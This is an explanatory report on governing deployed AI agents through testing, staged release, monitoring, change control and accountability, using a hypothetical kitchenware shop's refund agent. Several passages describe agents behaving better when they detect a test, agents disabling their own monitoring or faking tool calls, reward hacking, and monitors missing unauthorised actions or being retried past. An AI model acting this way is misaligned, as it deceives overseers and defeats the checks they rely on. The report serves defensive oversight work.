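Grading thousands of long runs by hand is impractical, so testers increasingly use language models to do it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea did this. The institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks with no attacker involved, including handling refund requests under a company's policy. The agents used imitation databases, file stores and email systems that, like a real company's, also contained material irrelevant to the task. Another language model played the user and gave short answers, so the agent had to ask for what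 it needed.

None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. They often finished a task but opened records they did not need, or sent information to someone who should not have received it. The institutes therefore scored correctness and safety separately.

Even a separate safety score can mislead. An agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in one, so the institutes marked criteria like this "not applicable" and left them out of the score. Suppose a task has ten safety criteria. An agent that gets stuck early and passes the only two that apply scores 100%, while one that finishes the task and passes nine of the ten scores 90%. To detect this, Baek and colleagues also tracked how many criteria did not apply.

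The testers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task and made them as factual as possible. "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to judge than a ban on disclosing "sensitive information", because an API key, a kind of password for software, is either in the email or not. The grading model also examined the content of the agent's tool calls, which matters because the agents' claims did not always match their actions. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* reports that agents sometimes assumed an action had succeeded.

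Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, an earlier account of the work, says that the grading model was not one of the models under test. This prevents a model from grading its own output, although different models can still miss the same errors. Human reviewers agreed with the general direction of the results but disagreed with the model graders on some judgements. The simulated users sometimes misled the agents or slipped into the agent's role, so a failed run may reflect a flaw in the test.

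Suppose the shop's grading model catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 1% of good runs. Over 3,000 runs it would raise about 30 false alarms, which an employee could check in two and a half hours. If the employee found no real failures among the alarms, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate would be about 0.125% (0.1% divided by 0.8). The shop can estimate the 80% catch rate by giving the grader runs that people have already judged, including some failures. Without that estimate, a clean record could mean that the grader misses most failures.

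### Agents that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves in tests as it would with real customers. Baek and colleagues found signs that agents detected they were in a simulation, even though the institutes had disguised local web domains and file paths that might reveal a test system, and had set the dates in the data to fit each story.

An agent that recognizes it is being tested could distort the results in either direction. It might take more care because it expects to be graded, or less because it concludes that no real customer will suffer. Extra care is the greater concern for deployers because it makes the agent look safer than it is.

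Suppose an agent recognises the test in 90% of runs and never fails in those. Of 300 clean runs, only 30 would then be evidence of how it treats real customers, and the upper bound on its live failure rate would be about 10% instead of 1%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 3,000 clean runs. Testers usually don't know how often an agent recognises the test, so they can't correct for it.

The shop could make the agent less likely to recognize a test by replaying last year's real requests, with names and addresses changed, instead of inventing customers. It could also search the logs for remarks about tests or simulations, and compare the failure rates of runs with and without them. If the agent fails less often when it mentions a test, the overall failure rate is probably lower than it would be in real use. A lack of such remarks is weaker evidence that the agent didn't recognize the test,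 since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision.

An agent's ability to recognise a test matters less for limits enforced in software, which hold whether or not the agent believes a customer is real. A shop can best check the agent's own judgement on the first live requests, if it grades them the same way as the tests.

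## Gradual release, monitoring and change control

An agent's first live requests provide valuable evidence of how it behaves, but its mistakes on them affect real people. IMDA therefore recommends releasing an agent gradually and continuing to monitor and test it afterwards. Some faults appear only in live use, especially in multi-agent systems, where agents may start to miscoordinate only after working together for some time.

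### Three ways to stage a release

Both versions of the framework suggest that deployers limit exposure at first by starting with trained or experienced users, a few secure tools and protocols, or lower-risk systems. The invented kitchenware shop could have its own employees enter refund requests before letting customers write to the agent directly. It could let the agent look up orders and draft emails before giving it the payment tool. Or it could have the agent issue store credit, which the shop can cancel, before connecting the agent to the payment company.

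Each restriction also hides some faults. Employees describe problems more clearly than customers do and have no reason to cheat, and an agent without the payment tool can't pay the same refund twice. Next, the shop could send the agent a random tenth of its normal requests, which would resemble the rest. Suppose a fault affects 5% of requests and the shop takes a week to notice it. An agent that handles all 30 requests a day would get 10 or 11 wrong, while one that handles three a day would get about one wrong. But a small release produces evidence slowly. At three requests a day, the shop would need 100 days to collect the 300 clean results that put the failure rate below about 1%.

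AI developers stage their own releases in a similar way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a sequence from sandboxed research to internal use, and then to release to outside customers.

### GovTech's coding assistants

GovTech combined all three restrictions when it introduced coding assistants, according to a case study that IMDA added in version 1.5. GovTech released Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026, after testing for problems such as hallucination, manipulation and compromised MCP servers. In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the assistants, because a small group of developers in one organisation is easier to train than the whole government. The employees could use them only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access, and the assistants could not connect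 to any MCP servers.

GovTech used this period to prepare for wider access. It began setting up central logging and monitoring and tried out a procedure for connecting to approved MCP servers from inside a sandbox. Testers then attacked these safeguards to see whether they worked.

The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case. GovTech planned to include developers in other government agencies, then outside vendors and contractors. Access to MCP servers has its own schedule. GovTech's developers get it before the rest of the government, starting with the design tool Figma, then others such as the code platform GitLab, according to demand and risk. Separate schedules are sensible because they make it easier for GovTech to tell whether new users or new tools caused a problem.

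The first phase mostly made the safeguards more convenient. GovTech fixed some faults in its network settings and let developers choose a sandbox built into the operating system, where an agent can run some commands without asking for approval. The original MCP procedure needed complex containers on developers' machines and infrastructure that GovTech had to host. The revised procedure uses the assistants' own sandboxes and, where available, a gateway managed by Cloudflare.

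These changes may well improve safety, because developers have less reason to avoid a procedure that is easy to follow. But IMDA doesn't report how many incidents occurred in either phase, so the case shows more clearly that a staged release exposes practical problems than that it prevents harm. The assistants also had no live MCP servers in the first phase, so it couldn't show how they behave with them. GovTech should monitor the first MCP connections as closely as it did the first users.

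### What to log

IMDA asks deployers to decide the purpose of monitoring before choosing what to log. They may want to stop a failure in progress, find its cause later, or audit the agent at regular intervals. Deployers should give priority to high-risk activities, such as payments and changes to database records, because agents produce far more log entries than anyone can read.

Version 1.5 adds that deployers should monitor several layers of the system. Suppose the double payment that the shop tested for happens in live use, and a customer receives an $80 refund twice:

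| Layer | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Conversation between customer and agent | She asked for one refund |
| Agent's tool calls | The agent called the payment tool twice, and the first call returned an error |
| Model's reasoning | The agent assumed that the first payment had failed |

The first layer shows that the customer was not at fault, the second suggests a problem with the payment tool, and the third suggests why the agent retried. The shop can now make the tool reject a second payment for the same claim.

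Version 1.5 also recommends connecting agents to the platforms engineers already use to trace faults. It mentions OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording how a request passes through several systems. The shop could then see the agent's call and the payment company's response in the same record.

### Alerts and responses

A threshold raises an alert when an agent meets a set condition, such as attempting unauthorised access or calling one tool too often. A threshold of 100 requests a minute would have caught the runaway billing agent in under half a minute. Thresholds are predictable and need few resources to run but, like rate limits, can miss an attacker who acts slowly enough to stay below them.

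Anomaly detection uses statistics or machine learning to find unusual behaviour. It could flag a tripling of refunds for cracked bowls in a week, even if nobody had written a rule for it. The cause might be fraud, a fault in the agent or a badly packed batch, so someone still has to investigate. The method also needs a record of normal behaviour, which a new agent doesn't have.

Another agent can monitor the first and judge its actions in context, for example by checking whether a refund matches the complaint. But two agents built on the same model may miss the same problems. Delegation also complicates review, as Anthropic found when designing the reviewing model for Claude Code's auto mode. When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, its request looks to the reviewing model like an instruction from the user, so a task that nobody asked for appears authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the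 work when the agent delegates it and again when the sub-agent returns the results.

Both versions of the framework match the response to the seriousness of the alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a more serious one may pause the agent until a person has assessed it, and a catastrophic failure may call for termination and a fallback. The shop might set these responses:

| Alert | Response |
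|---|---|
| The agent refuses 20% more claims than last week | An employee reads a sample on Friday |
| Four new accounts send nearly identical complaints within an hour | Software pauses those four cases until an employee has checked them |
| The agent repeatedly tries to open other customers' orders | Software stops the agent and cancels its credentials, and employees take over its work |

Version 1.5 adds that people should look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. An alert set at $10,000 would not have caught the inventory agent that split its orders into purchases of $9,999, but someone reading through a day's orders would probably have noticed.

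### Why most alerts can be false

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a large company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises

- true alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

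Only about 0.9% of the alarms (9 of 1,009) would therefore be for harmful calls. Reviewing all the alarms at two minutes each would take nearly 34 hours a day, more than four people's full-time work. Alert fatigue is likely because almost all the alarms would be false.

Pausing an agent at every alarm would be worse. If each tool call independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless tasks with 20 tool calls would stop and wait for a person (1 − 0.99^20). Attackers could also take a service offline by sending suspicious messages that trigger pauses.

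The company can reduce false alarms by concentrating on high-risk actions. Suppose 2,000 of the daily calls make payments, change records or send messages, and these include nine of the 10 harmful calls. The same detector would raise about eight true alarms and 20 false ones. Reviewing them would take less than an hour, and pausing the affected tasks would be reasonable. The company would miss about one more harmful call a day, but might still find it in the logs.

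This calculation somewhat underestimates false alarms because harmless payments look more like harmful ones than harmless file searches do. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of high-risk calls, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, still a tenth of the original number.

The problem is much smaller for the kitchenware shop, whose agent makes about 240 tool calls a day (30 requests with eight steps each). A 1% false alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a day, which an employee could check quickly.

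### How well automated monitors perform

Some of the best published figures come from Anthropic's tests of auto mode. Anthropic ran the reviewing model on 10,000 real tool calls by employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. A fast filter, which errs on the side of blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions. A slower check then reasoned about whatever the filter had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

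With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate is more certain, and applying both figures to the large company gives:

| Calls monitored | Detector | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| All 100,000 | Catches 83%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 8 | 400 | 2% |
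| 2,000 high-risk | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 2,000 high-risk | Catches 83%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 7 | 8 | 48% |

Narrowing the scope of review helps more than improving the detector. Auto mode already does some of this by exempting tools that only read or search from the reviewing model's checks. It also exempts edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can check and undo later.

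In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitoring model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A refund agent's monitor could make the same mistake by treating an employee's approval of one unusual refund as permission for the next.

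How well a monitor performs depends heavily on how difficult the cases are. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which authorised and unauthorised targets were close together. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (19.8%). Some types of action skip its reviewing model, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of unauthorised actions of the types the model does examine. Because the tasks were chosen to be ambiguous, these error rates don't measure how often the monitor fails in ordinary work. A deployer can avoid some of these failures by stating exactly what the agent may change.

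Monitors can also improve through testing. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the reviewing model more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also did better on the attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic.

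OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which models that read logs afterwards caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score without properly doing the task. The models also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about two in five alarms were real. That share is far higher than in the calculation above, probably because the logs contained far more misbehaviour. It would be lower on a company's normal traffic.

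OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced a much more manageable number of alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the system covered tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day. Many came from OpenAI's deliberate attacks, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. The system flagged every case that employees had reported separately, a fairly easy test because employees report only what they notice. The low number of alerts doesn't show how much the system missed. The system also worked after the fact, so it could support an investigation but not stop a payment.

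OpenAI's later *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with more layers: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Like auto mode's two stages, this arrangement can limit the slow, expensive checks to a small share of the traffic.

Blocking an action is often better than pausing the whole agent. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. However, an agent that keeps trying gets several attempts. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be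 43% (1 − 0.83^3). The real figure is probably lower because the monitor is likely to treat similar attempts alike. For payments, the shop might still prefer to stop the agent after the first block.

Version 1.5 asks deployers to use what they learn from monitoring to update tests and training data. If the shop saves only the failures its monitor catches, its tests will miss the same problems the monitor misses. The shop should also replay known harmful cases to measure what share the monitor catches, and have someone read a random sample of runs that raised no alarm.

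### Protecting the monitor from the agent

Version 1.5 recommends logs that nobody can delete, so that evidence of a failure survives for investigation and compliance. An attacker who controls an agent has reason to erase its logs. An agent may also delete them without an attacker, for example when someone asks it to free up disk space and it removes old log files.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Monitoring should therefore be outside an agent's permissions, as IMDA advises for OpenClaw. The shop could send its logs to a separate account that the agent cannot log in to, and where entries can be added but not changed. A separate system should raise an alert if entries stop arriving, since a monitoring failure could otherwise be mistaken for a day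 with little activity.

Even a permanent log can contain entries that were false when written. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an incident in which agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. The shop should therefore check its log against the payment company's own record of refunds. *Embedded Assessments* also warns that some activity may be exempt from monitoring, or go to a weaker monitor by mistake. Outside testers can check whether an agent can get its own traffic past the monitor.

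### Change control

A monitor may show that an agent has changed, but a deployer can often review a change before it takes effect. IMDA added advice on this in version 1.5 because a small modification to a complex system can have large effects. If a forecasting agent starts reporting in thousands of units, for instance, a procurement agent that expects single units may order far too little. The framework identifies four kinds of event that should trigger a review:

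| Trigger | IMDA's examples | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model update, changed tool | The supplier replaces the model |
| Environmental | New domain or business context | The shop starts selling electrical appliances |
| Performance | Anomalies, worse results | Twice as many customers dispute a refusal |
| Regulatory | New compliance requirements | A new law changes when a refund is due |

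Riskier changes should get deeper reviews. A minor change, such as a refined prompt, may need only a light review. A material change, such as a model update or a change in autonomy, may need a full governance review. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

IMDA's example of a minor change is questionable because a few words can considerably change an agent's behaviour. Suppose the shop adds "give upset customers the benefit of the doubt" to the refund agent's instructions. If the agent then pays 90 more of its 900 monthly requests, at an average of $50 each, the change costs $4,500 a month. The shop should judge a change by its possible effect on the agent's decisions and run at least a short set of tests after every edit.

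### A new model for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's supplier announces that it will withdraw the current model in two months. Switching to the new model is a material change even if that model is better in general, because the agent's success rate might rise from 92% to 95% while the agent discloses customers' addresses more often.

The $100 refund cap and the limits on the order tool don't depend on the model, so they need only a few quick checks. The shop can focus its review on the model's judgement and its emails. It would rerun its saved test cases, including past failures, and add some new ones.

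It could then let the new model recommend a decision on each live request while the old one still makes the decisions. If the two disagree on 5% of the 900 monthly requests, an employee would have to read only 45 cases, which takes less than four hours. This comparison would not reveal mistakes that both models make, so she should also read some cases on which they agree.

An alert for unusual activity may also go off all day if the new model makes 12 tool calls per request instead of the old model's eight. The shop should raise the alert threshold only after checking that the extra calls are harmless. It can then send a tenth of the requests to the new model and increase the share in steps, keeping the old model available in case it has to switch back.

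Suppliers don't announce every model update. At the professional services firm PwC Singapore, the team that built an agent for drafting reports watches for model changes and handles updates through the firm's normal change process, so that end users don't have to. The shop could ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model. It could also run 50 randomly chosen test cases every night. If a change made 10% of cases fail, the tests would almost certainly reveal it, but if only 1% failed, the chance of noticing on any given night would be about 40%.

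## Duties of deployers, suppliers, staff and end users

If a supplier changes a model without notice, the kitchenware shop's refund agent may start refusing honest claims. Customers will complain to the shop, because few will have heard of the supplier. IMDA's framework holds the shop accountable too. However many other companies helped to make an agent, the organisation that deploys it and the people who oversee it remain accountable for its actions, though they are not necessarily legally liable.

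### The chain of parties

IMDA lists six kinds of party. Version 1.5 of the framework separated platform providers from system providers because the company that hosts an agent may have no say in what the agent is used for.

| Party | Typical contribution | At the kitchenware shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | The AI company whose model the shop uses |
| Platform provider | Offers a service for building and running agents | A cloud company |
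| Tool provider | Connects agents to data and services | The payment company |
| System provider or app developer | Assembles the agent | The shop |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to use | The shop |
| End users | Deal with the agent or use it in their work | Customers, and the employee who approves large refunds |

With so many parties, each can blame another. After the refund agent paid a customer twice, the payment company could blame the model for retrying, the model's developer could blame the payment company's error message, and both could blame the shop for not checking for duplicates. Holding the shop accountable is reasonable because it decided to let the agent pay refunds and could have added the check. This is less reasonable if the shop rents a finished agent and cannot change its tools. It still chooses which agent to rent and what to let it do, but it depends on the supplier for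 much of the rest.

### Roles inside the organisation

IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups:

- Key decision makers, such as board members and department heads, set the goals for using agents. They decide which uses to permit, what data agents may access, and how the organisation manages risk and escalates problems.
- Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agent, plan any phased release, and teach people to use it responsibly.
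- Cybersecurity teams define the basic protections that every agent needs, model threats and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses.
- Users, meaning employees who rely on the agent's output, follow the usage policies, attend training and report faults promptly.

Under this illustrative split, product teams test their own work. Cybersecurity teams provide some independent scrutiny, but they look for ways an attacker could get in and may not notice that an agent refuses one honest claim in 20. Somebody outside the product team should check for that kind of failure. At the shop, this could be the employee who used to decide refunds.

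A small shop won't have four teams, so its owner may hold several of the roles. She can still write down who is responsible for each task, such as approving a higher refund cap or reading the alerts.

### PwC Singapore's report-drafting system

PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. The user specifies the sections, and three agents, working mostly in sequence, retrieve source material and produce a draft in seconds from PwC's standard templates. IMDA describes four roles:

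1. The use case owner confirms that the system meets a real business need and suits its purpose. The owner remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it properly.
2. The Technology Risk Management Team helps to assess security, compliance and other risks. It advises on controls, including access rights and the data sources that the system may use.
3. The AI Factory, the team that built the system, chooses the models, writes the prompts, sets up the tools and guardrails, and maintains the system.
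4. End users and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy, completeness and consistency with PwC's methods before anyone relies on it.

Suppose a draft quotes a tax rate that changed last month. The specialist should catch the error. If she misses it, the AI Factory can investigate why the system used the old rate, and the use case owner can ask whether specialists have enough time to check. If the old rate came from a template, it is less clear who should have corrected the template. PwC updates the templates when regulations change, but IMDA's account does not assign that job to any of the four roles.

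A separate risk team and a named owner make it harder to blame everything on the last reviewer. Review is still the weak point, because the system writes a draft in seconds but a specialist needs much longer to check the sources. PwC tells its staff to treat the output as a first draft that supports but does not replace their professional judgement. IMDA doesn't report how long reviewers spend on a draft or how many errors they find.

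### What to obtain from suppliers

IMDA advises deployers to make sure their contracts with suppliers state who is responsible for what, especially on security, performance and data protection. A performance guarantee may not cover accuracy. For example, a supplier's promise that a refund agent will be available 99.9% of the time allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month and doesn't limit how many refunds the agent gets wrong. A shop would benefit more from a maximum error rate on an agreed set of test cases and advance notice of model changes. The contract should also say how long the supplier keeps customers' messages and whether it may train models on them.

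A contract doesn't let the deployer see what the agent is doing. With an outside supplier's agent, the deployer may not know what information the agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, or how the supplier stores and uses the data. IMDA therefore recommends asking for disclosures and for technical features that let the deployer check and limit the agent:

| Request | How it helps the deployer | What can still go wrong |
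|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of capabilities and data handling | Shows whether the agent suits the task | The supplier omits a weakness or doesn't know about it |
| Scoped API keys | Limit a connection to, say, reading orders | The agent misuses the access it has |
| An identity token for each agent | Distinguishes one agent's actions from another's | A correctly identified agent makes a mistake |
| Logs of tool calls and access history | Help to trace a wrong refund or a data leak | The supplier loses entries or leaves some out |

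Disclosures are the hardest of these to verify. They may also be hard to compare, as VentureBeat found when it looked for the major model developers' prompt injection results.

### When a supplier refuses

If a supplier leaves gaps in the contract, IMDA advises the deployer to reconsider whether the risk is tolerable. If the product lacks the necessary controls, the deployer can look for another product, build its own, or limit the agent's use, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

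A large bank can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a shop that pays $200 a month probably has to accept the supplier's standard terms or leave. Competing products may come with similar terms, and building an agent requires a developer, which many small firms don't have.

Narrowing the use is more realistic because a shop can often do it without the supplier's agreement. Suppose a shop rents a refund agent whose supplier won't provide logs of its tool calls. The shop could keep the agent disconnected from the payment company and use it only to recommend decisions. If an employee took two minutes to handle each of the 900 smaller requests, she would need 30 hours a month, and the shop would still save 45 of the 75 hours the agent could have saved. The payment company's records would show every refund she made. Large companies also narrow the use. MSD, for example, confines vendors'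 agents to the vendors' own platforms.

But the refund agent still has to read customers' messages. If the supplier won't explain how it stores them, the shop must do without the agent or accept a risk that falls mostly on its customers. The framework has no model contract or standard questionnaire for suppliers. Either would probably help a small firm more than advice to negotiate, because a supplier could answer the same questions once for every firm it supplies.

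### What to tell people who deal with an agent

IMDA distinguishes two kinds of end user. Some, such as customers requesting a refund or employees asking about leave, deal with an agent that acts for an organisation. Others, such as programmers with a coding assistant, use an agent in their own work. According to Baker McKenzie, IMDA already asked deployers in version 1.0 of the framework to tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions, and to train people so that they keep essential skills.

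For people who deal with an agent, the current text recommends explaining:

- that they are dealing with an agent, with a notice in the chat window or other interface and not only in separate documents
- which actions and decisions the organisation has authorised the agent to take
- how the organisation collects, stores and uses their data, with explicit consent where necessary
- what their own responsibilities are, such as checking the agent's information
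- which person to contact if the agent malfunctions or they disagree with a decision.

Describing the agent's powers too precisely can help fraudsters. If the shop announces that the agent pays claims of up to $100 without an employee's approval, they will know how much to claim. The shop could instead say that the agent can approve small refunds and passes larger ones to an employee, which is accurate and tells honest customers what they need to know.

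Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, uses one agent in its own human resources department to help screen job candidates and another to schedule interviews. According to IMDA, users learn from the interface that the tool runs on AI and supports only certain actions. Factsheets list what an agent can do, such as summarise a candidate's profile, and what it cannot do, such as decide whom to hire or change an employee's records. When the screening agent makes a recommendation, it also shows the data it used, the main factors and any uncertainties.

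The list of things the agent cannot do saves users from having to guess. Software can enforce part of the list by denying the agent permission to change records. But permission settings cannot stop a recruiter from following every recommendation without thinking, and the agent's explanations could make her more likely to do so.

Workday's explanations also go to the recruiter. IMDA mentions no explanation for candidates whom the agent rates poorly, who may never have used it. IMDA's two categories of end user leave out people who are affected by an agent without interacting or working with it.

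### Training people who work with an agent

Employees who work with an agent need the same information plus training. IMDA wants them to learn when to use the agent, how to instruct it, and how it commonly fails, such as by hallucinating or getting stuck in a loop after an error. They should also get refresher training and a way to report the agent's mistakes. People who review the agent's work also need to know the subject, because someone who has an agent write software from plain-language requests may be unable to tell whether the code is robust.

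The shop could train a new employee on its own saved cases. It might show her 20 past proposals, five of them wrong, and have her decide on each before she learns the answer. At five minutes each, this would take less than two hours, and the shop would learn which mistakes she tends to miss.

The payments company Ant International is trialling a method called the High-Order Program (HOP), which lets employees help to design the agents they use for work such as checking data quality and cybersecurity. An employee describes a goal in plain language, and the software drafts a step-by-step procedure that she can read and edit. If there is no established procedure, the software proposes several, with confidence scores. Once she approves one, the software turns it into code.

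In IMDA's example, the employee wants to detect reverse shell attacks, in which malicious code on a company's computer connects out to the attacker, bypassing defences against incoming connections. She asks whether any outgoing connections look suspicious. The software suggests examining file names, file locations and the addresses that the computer contacts, and she refines the procedure before approving it. The finished agent checks its results, for example by querying other language models or by trying to reconstruct the original task from the answer, and stops after a set number of failed checks.

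This gives employees more control than an approve-or-reject button, and a compliance officer can review the procedure without reading code. But an employee who knows little about reverse shells may not notice that the procedure omits an important sign of an attack. The later checks may not reveal the omission either, because the agent could follow an incomplete procedure perfectly. IMDA gives no results from the trial.

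### Whether people lose their skills

Agents often take over entry-level tasks, which also serve as training for new staff. IMDA warns that employees may lose basic operational knowledge and be unable to do critical work by hand when an agent fails. It advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough training and practice to maintain those skills. Version 1.5 expanded this warning and cites as an example a study that found nearly the opposite.

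*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examined 5,172 customer support workers at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant suggested replies during chats, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. With the assistant, they solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that during software outages, when the assistant was unavailable, workers remained more productive than they had been before they first got it. The gains were largest among those who had used the assistant for longer and followed its suggestions more closely, which suggests that they had learned from it rather than merely come to depend on it. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

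One finding from the study weakly supports IMDA's concern. The most skilled workers followed more suggestions over time, even though the suggestions slightly reduced the quality of their conversations. But everyone in the study still handled their own chats. An employee whose agent handles refunds from start to finish gets much less practice, so the study can't show whether her skills would last.

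### Evidence from doctors and programmers

Two studies measured how well doctors examined the bowel without AI after working with a tool that highlights possible growths. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unassisted examinations before and after clinics introduced the tool, as *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used such a tool. The figures show the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth:

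| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures count adenomas, growths that can become cancer, while the Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 mm. The Polish fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients. HMP Global Learning Network reported a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study covered only three months on each side of the change, and differences in the patients could explain some of the fall.

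Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unassisted performance in either group after adjusting for differences between patients, but their trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

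The evidence on programmers is closer to IMDA's concern because it includes agents that do the work themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

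The students who used the agent finished faster and more accurately, but they understood their own code less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. When both groups then had to extend their code without the agent, those who had used it did not do much better, even though they started with better code. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically also tended to understand less.

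This matters for human oversight because the students could review every edit and read a summary of the agent's work, yet reviewing taught them less than writing. Differences in skill were also harder to see with the agent. Students who knew more about web programming scored higher on the first task when they used the chatbot, but nearly everybody scored well with the agent. A manager who sees only finished work might not realise that an employee no longer understands it. The experiment used GPT-4.1, now an old model, but a more capable agent would leave the student even less to write.

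The effect of AI on learning can depend on how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Participants who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains when it was no longer available. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so some of this difference may reflect who they were rather than how they used it.

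*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, reports patterns that fit the same distinction between using AI to support practice and using it to replace practice. Most agents replace practice, since companies deploy them to do the work. IMDA's warning is therefore plausible, even though the study IMDA cites does not support it.

### Keeping people in practice

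If the kitchenware shop's employees were out of practice and took eight minutes per request instead of five, covering for the agent for a week would take them about 28 hours instead of 17, and they would probably make more mistakes.

The shop could keep employees in practice by having them handle a random 5% of the smaller requests by hand, which would be 45 requests and less than four hours of work a month. The agent could also recommend a decision on each of these requests, which the employee would see only after making her own. Comparing the two decisions would give the shop an independent check on the agent.

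Trying a task before getting AI help also matters for learning. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse after the researchers took it away. Weaker players may ask for more help, which could explain part of the result. The paper suggests encouraging people to try a puzzle before they get help, or giving them only a hint.

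Practice for existing staff doesn't help if a company stops hiring beginners. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. Other economic changes may account for some of that fall, but the researchers still found a 16% relative decline across the occupations most exposed to AI after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. *Vibe Coding* warns of a shortage of senior developers in five to ten years, just as companies need more people who can check AI's work. A single company has little reason to prevent this, because beginners may leave for a competitor after it has paid to train them.

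### Asking users to double-check

IMDA mentions double-checking all the information an agent provides as one responsibility that a deployer might give users. A critic could object that this shifts blame to the people with the least control. A shop's customer, for example, did not choose the model, cannot read the logs and may have no other way to ask for a refund.

IMDA's framework gives deployers little excuse for shifting blame to users. It holds deployers accountable throughout and says they should give users enough information to hold the organisation accountable. But it also extends accountability to end users without explaining what should happen when a user fails to check. A careless deployer could therefore display a warning and use it to blame users for every mistake.

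A customer can check little of what the refund agent does. She can see whether an email names the right order and amount, but she probably can't tell whether the agent applied the refund policy correctly, and she can't know whether it sent her address to a stranger. She has good reason to report a wrongly refused claim but little reason to report money she wasn't owed. If she has to phone the shop to confirm everything the agent tells her, the agent saves neither her nor the shop any time.

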